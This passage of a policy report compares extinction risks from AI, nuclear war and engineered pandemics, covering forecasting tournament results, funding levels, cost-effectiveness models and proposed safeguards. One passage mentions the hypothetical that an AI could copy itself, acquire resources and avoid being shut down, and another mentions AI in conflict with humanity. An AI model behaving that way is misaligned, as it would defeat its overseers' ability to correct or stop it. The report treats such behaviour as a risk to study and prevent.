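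The form of the question can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds put it about a million times lower than people who gave it as a percentage, which is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. Someone with only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely may answer 1% when asked for a percentage, but something like the odds of winning a lottery when asked for odds. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had opinions, but nobody had tested this when the results came out.

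Experts can also contradict themselves. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* describes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers two questions about the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. One question covered all future advances in AI, and the other covered only humans' failure to control AI. The typical answer to the second question was higher, even though the second danger is part of the first and so can't be more likely.

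### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. They show that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

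| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results are a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. Someone who began with equal confidence in both groups and looked only at the Olympiad result should have moved to odds of 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favour (8.6 ÷ 2.3). Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives odds of 65 to 1, but the evidence is much weaker than that because the results all depended on rapid improvement in language models and so were not independent.

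The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Someone who correctly forecasts the speed of progress may still be wrong about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. For example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

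Neither group did better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. That rule works well for many short-range questions but is little help in predicting an event that has never happened. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were usually resolved within two years.

A follow-up survey can help estimate how much the superforecasters' figures should change in response to faster AI progress. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered it had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and would raise this to 1% if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. AI experts would go from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster convinced by the recent results that such AI will arrive by 2070 would therefore raise their estimate more than fourfold, but it would still be below the experts' original 2%.

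The Institute asked a few XPT forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their earlier estimates. On Metaculus, however, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus estimates on questions like this have their own problems, because a forecaster loses nothing by being wrong about extinction.

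### A disagreement about timing

After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Participants spent up to 100 hours each on the question, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Institute's research director says that the groups understood each other's arguments. They disagreed mainly about when the danger would come. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction or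 the loss of half the population together with a large fall in well-being.

The groups also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates for 2100 closer together. The best single question they found was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but such a finding would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

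Another of these questions was whether two major powers would declare war and fight for at least a year. Karger thinks the concerned group expected such a war to speed up investment in AI and so increase the danger from it. Their estimate of the risk from AI therefore included some futures that begin with a war between states.

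## How should the comparison affect what gets funded and regulated?

The likelier cause of extinction is not always the one to work on first, because some risks are easier to reduce than others. What a sum of money achieves depends on both the size of the risk and how much of it the money can remove:

**risk removed = probability of extinction × share of that probability the money removes**

If $1 billion would remove 1% of a 1% risk, the chance of extinction would fall by 0.01 percentage points. If the same sum would remove 20% of a 0.1% risk, the chance would fall by 0.02 points. The second danger is a tenth as likely, but spending the money on it would reduce the chance of extinction by twice as much.

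Surveys of forecasters help estimate how likely each catastrophe is, but they hardly help estimate how much a grant would reduce the risk. A funder who thinks war is three times as likely as a pandemic to kill everyone should still fund work on pandemics if a grant would remove more than three times as large a share of the pandemic risk as of the war risk. That is quite possible, because a charity can buy respirators but can't buy a change in another country's launch procedures.

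### Current spending

The first money to reach a field usually funds its best projects, so the value of more money depends on how much others already give. According to its September 2026 *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million, and then to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

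Other AI safety funders are growing too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 grantmakers expected to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026. Private funding for nuclear risk has fallen. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, gives totals of $83.7 million in 2018 and $27.2 million in 2021, the year the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders, announced it was leaving the field. A newer group of funders makes fairly small grants, such as one listed by Carnegie Corporation of New York that gives the Atlantic Council $680,000 for work on preventing nuclear crises.

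| Field | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, private | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | 13 grantmakers, with some money counted twice; leaves out spending by AI companies and governments |
| Biosecurity, private | Over $150 million by September 2026 | Coefficient Giving only |
| Biosecurity, government | Almost $13 billion in 2017 | US federal health security programmes, which also deal with natural outbreaks |
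| Nuclear risk, private | $27.2 million in 2021 | Foundation grants for nuclear issues |

The AI funding total probably includes some money for stopping pandemics, because the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biological defence. Government totals can also obscure gaps in funding. The treaty banning biological weapons had three support staff in 2017, costing less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban had a budget of about $77 million.

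A rough way to account for existing spending is to assume that each doubling of a field's budget removes the same share of its risk. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the risk divided by current spending. With the XPT experts' medians and the private sums in the table, a dollar spent on nuclear risk reduces risk about three times as much as a dollar spent on biosecurity and 12 times as much as one spent on AI safety. Nuclear risk also ranks first with the superforecasters' medians.

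That result depends heavily on which spending is counted. Adding the $13 billion of government money would make the next biosecurity dollar look almost 90 times less valuable, and the table has no comparable government figure for preventing nuclear war. The shortage of private money is a good reason to look for nuclear projects, but governments control the weapons, so a foundation may find few projects that would change much.

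### People now alive and future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only people now alive count, the first war is almost as bad as the second, because it kills about 8.1 billion people and the second kills 82 million more. Parfit thought that if future generations count equally, the second war is worse than the first by much more than the first is worse than peace, because extinction also prevents all later lives.

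This can reverse the order of priorities. The table below uses the invented probabilities from the beginning of the report. It assumes that a global catastrophe short of extinction kills a billion people and that extinction prevents 100 trillion future lives.

| | War | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe | 5% | 0.2% |
| Chance of extinction | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 50 million | 2.7 million |
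| Expected loss of future lives | 5 billion | 10 billion |

Someone who counts only people now alive should be about 18 times as concerned about war as about an engineered pandemic, while someone who also counts future generations should be twice as concerned about the pandemic. The pandemic becomes the greater concern once extinction would prevent more than about 950 billion future lives. A population of 10 billion people who each live for 80 years would reach that number in about 7,600 years, so which danger deserves more concern depends partly on how long humanity would otherwise last.

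*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* describes an argument by Alexandrie and Eden that preventing some other shocks to the population can be as valuable as preventing extinction. For example, an event that left every later generation a tenth smaller would prevent a tenth as many future lives as extinction would. If it were ten times as likely, the expected loss would be the same. This would favour work on war in the table above if populations did not recover, but they usually have recovered after past disasters.

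### What does a year of life cost?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. They put the cost at about $250 billion for a century and assumed that this would remove 1% of the extinction risk from biological weapons. Their formula is

**cost per year of life saved = *C* ÷ (*N* × *L* × *R*)**

where *C* is the cost, *N* is the expected number of such events in a century, *L* is the number of years of life lost in each, and *R* is the share of the risk removed. They took *L* to be 10^16 years for extinction, roughly what 10 billion people would live through in a million years. With a 2% risk per century, the highest of their estimates, a year of life costs about 12 cents. With the lowest, it costs $1,600.

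The same spending looks far less cost-effective against smaller attacks, even assuming it would prevent 20% of the deaths. For attacks that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people, it costs at least $250,000 per year of life saved.

Most of the benefit goes to people who do not yet exist. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5% a year, the cost rose to between $1,300 and $52,000 under their survey-based model, which would still compare well with health care in rich countries. Under their two lower models, the cost rose to at least $190,000, well above the $100,000 they treat as a reasonable limit for health spending.

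Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that their calculation ignores every other danger. People who survive a pathogen this century might die in a war or an AI catastrophe in the next one, so preventing the pandemic would not guarantee a million years of life. He also doubts that spending today can reduce the risk in distant centuries.

| Cost per year of life | Original estimate | Total extinction risk is 20% a century | Same, and only this century's risk falls |
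|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Dangerous research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Power law | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The upper figures for the survey in the last two columns are ten times Thorstad's because he starts the survey's risk range at 0.5% per century, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie start it at 0.05%. Thorstad suggests that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, which is below every range in the last column.

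### Does a high risk make prevention less valuable?

Thorstad develops the objection in *High risk, low reward* with a simple model. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each brings the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

***v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r***

At a risk of 20% a century, that is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Avoiding extinction this century saves the current century and the expected future after it, which together are worth *v* ÷ *r*. An action that removes a share *f* of this century's risk lowers the chance of extinction by *f* × *r*, so its value is *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r*. The risk cancels out, leaving *f* × *v*. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth no more than halving a 2% risk, because the larger risk also makes the expected future shorter. Each is worth half a century of human life, which is a lot but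 not an astronomical amount.

Reducing extinction risk this century is far more valuable if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 20 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad calls the claim that risk will fall this way the "time of perils" hypothesis and thinks the evidence for it is weak.

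One reply is that nobody can be confident the risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. It also points out that averaging over different estimates of a constant risk favours the lower ones. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% a century, the expected future is about 500 centuries long, and nearly all of that comes from the 0.1% case.

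In the hypothetical comparison between war and a pandemic, the pandemic comes first only if there are at least 950 billion expected future lives. A constant 20% risk leaves about 50 billion, but a 7% or 8% chance that the risk will be 0.1% instead is enough to raise the total above 950 billion. Thorstad's arithmetic is right, and it shows that very pessimistic people can't assume a vast future when they argue for prevention. Prevention can still be important to someone who thinks lasting safety is reasonably possible, but that person's priorities will depend heavily on a long future that may never happen.

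### A case that ignores future generations

Governments may not need to settle which is more likely. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for prevention on the basis of American lives alone. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least five billion people, and propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They believe these measures would reduce the risk of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

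Each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the measures would save about 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

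Counting only the benefits to living Americans, the measures would break even if they reduced the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.1 points, which they defend as a low bar but do not derive. They start from a 1.85% risk of catastrophe per decade, which relies on Ord's estimates, so a 0.1-point reduction would mean removing about one-twentieth of the risk. If the real risk were a tenth as large, the same reduction would mean removing over half of it. The economic case is therefore good if Ord's estimates are roughly right, but doubtful if they are far too high.

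Defence against pathogens accounts for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, while nuclear risk and AI safety account for up to $10 billion each. The nuclear measures would be as good value as the pathogen measures if they removed only a thirtieth as much risk.

Shulman and Thornley think that people who care about future generations should support this kind of policy too. A government that put the distant future first might tax people heavily to build sealed underground colonies, or pay researchers to stop developing risky technologies, and voters would soon remove it. Refuges would still be worth building if citizens were willing to pay for them.

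### Measures against war

The cheapest measures against AI-driven war are rules about what machines may control. Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments keep AI out of nuclear command systems, agree not to launch cyberattacks on one another's systems, and take American land-based missiles off high alert. These steps would give leaders more time and less reason to fear that a rival had disabled their weapons.

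Governments' promises to keep people in charge of launch decisions are hard to check, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily see how much a president relies on a machine's advice. Older arms control has also weakened. The United States and Russia extended New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, only until February 2026.

Communication between rivals matters just as much in a crisis, but Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers had procedures for it during the Cold War and that nothing similar exists yet for AI more capable than people. A channel for reporting that an AI system has malfunctioned could keep a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would do little to avert a preventive war, in which neither side misunderstands the other.

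Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about how well many nuclear measures would work. For instance, taking missiles off alert makes a hasty launch less likely in peacetime. But if both sides rushed to put them back on alert during a crisis, each could think the other was preparing to strike.

### Measures against pathogens

The main proposals to prevent an engineered pandemic are to screen orders for synthetic DNA, make laboratories safer and detect outbreaks sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the experts who forecast a large benefit from safeguards assumed that screening would be mandatory. An attacker could evade a voluntary system by finding one supplier that doesn't take part, and could evade a law that covers only one country by using a supplier elsewhere.

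Shulman and Thornley suggest making laboratories safer through better training, equipment and risk assessments, which a government can require of laboratories it funds. They also want the staff of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention to have the power to investigate suspected breaches. That would make a secret state programme riskier for the country running it but would do nothing about an individual working alone.

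Surveillance can help against both accidents and attacks. One proposed American network would test rivers and wastewater for genetic material from any organism that was becoming more common, so it could detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. It would cost about $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. It is the most expensive new item on Shulman and Thornley's list, and a smaller trial could show whether the alarms come early enough to justify the cost.

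Millett and Snyder-Beattie also suggest much cheaper experiments. A government could pay people or companies to avoid catching influenza for a year while keeping power and sanitation running. This would show which precautions essential workers can maintain, without anyone handling a dangerous pathogen.

### Safeguards on AI

Several different measures are called AI safeguards. Filters that block dangerous biology questions reduce the help a human attacker can get from AI. Research on making AI systems do what people intend reduces the risk of a conflict between AI and humanity, including one in which the AI uses a pathogen. Neither would stop a government from attacking a rival because it feared the rival's AI, even if that AI were perfectly obedient.

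US federal policy relies heavily on companies' decisions. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's promise to remove regulatory barriers to win the AI race, and Trump's statement in September 2026 that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. Private funders are trying to fill some of the gaps. By November 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, according to Manifund. By then, the OpenAI Foundation had appointed a head of biological defence but had not published the list of AI resilience grants it was finalising in June.

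Companies may be more willing to let one another inspect their security than to let a government do it, but rivals also have reasons to keep secrets. Although a prize can start such inspections, it can't force a company to delay a system that fails one.

### Work that helps under either ranking

Some measures are worth taking whichever danger is larger. Michael Vermeer of RAND wrote in Scientific American that reducing the number of nuclear weapons and improving pandemic surveillance would make extinction less likely whether or not AI was the cause. He also argues that people who doubt AI could kill everyone still have reason to support AI safety research, because the same work can prevent smaller and more certain harms.

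Kempkey and colleagues name five causes that several risks share: poor information, shorter decision times, great powers' perceptions of threat, the spread of AI capabilities, and the weakening of international norms. Slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities could help with both terrorism and the loss of control over AI. Norms could restrain states from attacking one another and building biological weapons. Shorter decision times seem to matter much less for a pandemic than for a nuclear crisis.

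A cause that affects several risks is a better target only if people can change it. Kempkey and colleagues have not tested how easily anyone could change these five causes, and they recommend studying that next. It might be easier to improve one country's laboratory inspections than to make great powers trust each other.

A measure that reduces both risks can be the better choice even if it is less effective against each one than a specialised measure. Suppose one of the two extinction risks is 1% and the other is 0.1%, but nobody knows which. A specialised programme would remove 10% of one risk, and a shared programme at the same cost would remove 6% of both. The shared programme would reduce the combined risk by 0.066 percentage points, whichever risk is larger. The specialised programme would reduce it by an average of 0.055 points if the funder had an even chance of picking the larger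 risk. It would be the better choice only if the funder were more than about 62% confident of having picked correctly.

That is an argument for shared measures, not for giving every cause a little money. If a detection network needs $500 million before it works, dividing $1 billion equally among three such networks leaves none of them working. Coefficient Giving says it expects to turn down many good proposals so it can concentrate on the most important ones. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a single new research organisation. It also says staff time limits it more than money does, which is another reason to avoid many small grants, since each takes time to assess.

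Concentrating on one risk makes less sense for the field as a whole than for a single funder. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86% of its $34 million to AI and 7% to biosecurity in 2025. That may be reasonable if other funders cover pathogens. If every funder made the same choice, cheap ways to reduce the other risks would go unfunded.

### When reducing one risk raises another

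A government might race to build the most capable AI in order to design vaccines faster and protect its networks. Rivals would see that the same AI could help break into their command systems or design weapons. Besides the dangers of war described earlier, Rendall and colleagues warn that such a race would tempt developers to neglect safety. They don't think China is yet determined to race for superintelligence, so an American sprint meant to beat China could prompt it to start racing.

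Defensive AI could easily add as much extinction risk through conflict as it removes from pathogens. If it halved a 0.02% risk of extinction from pathogens, that risk would fall by 0.01 percentage points. Raising a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI-driven conflict by a tenth would cancel that reduction. A funder who looked only at pandemics would judge the work a great success because they would miss the added risk from conflict.

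Stopping AI altogether would avoid that danger, but it would also give up medical and economic benefits. Vermeer rejects a shutdown, arguing that people care too much about those benefits to lose them over a highly uncertain catastrophe. Governments can instead fund AI for detecting outbreaks or testing vaccines without trying to be first to superintelligence. Sharing the results would give rivals less to fear.

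Research on pathogens involves a similar conflict. Scientists may want to alter a virus to learn to defend against it, but each new laboratory adds some chance of an escape, and another country may suspect a weapons programme. Work on air filters, respirators and general detection methods avoids most of this problem because it doesn't require making the pathogen.

Even nuclear disarmament can make war more likely if it leaves a state's remaining weapons easier to destroy. In the earlier example of an attack on 20 hidden launchers, keeping only five would raise the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 36% to 77%. Smaller arsenals would still do less damage in a war, so states should first cut the weapons that are easiest to destroy and keep the ones that can survive an attack.
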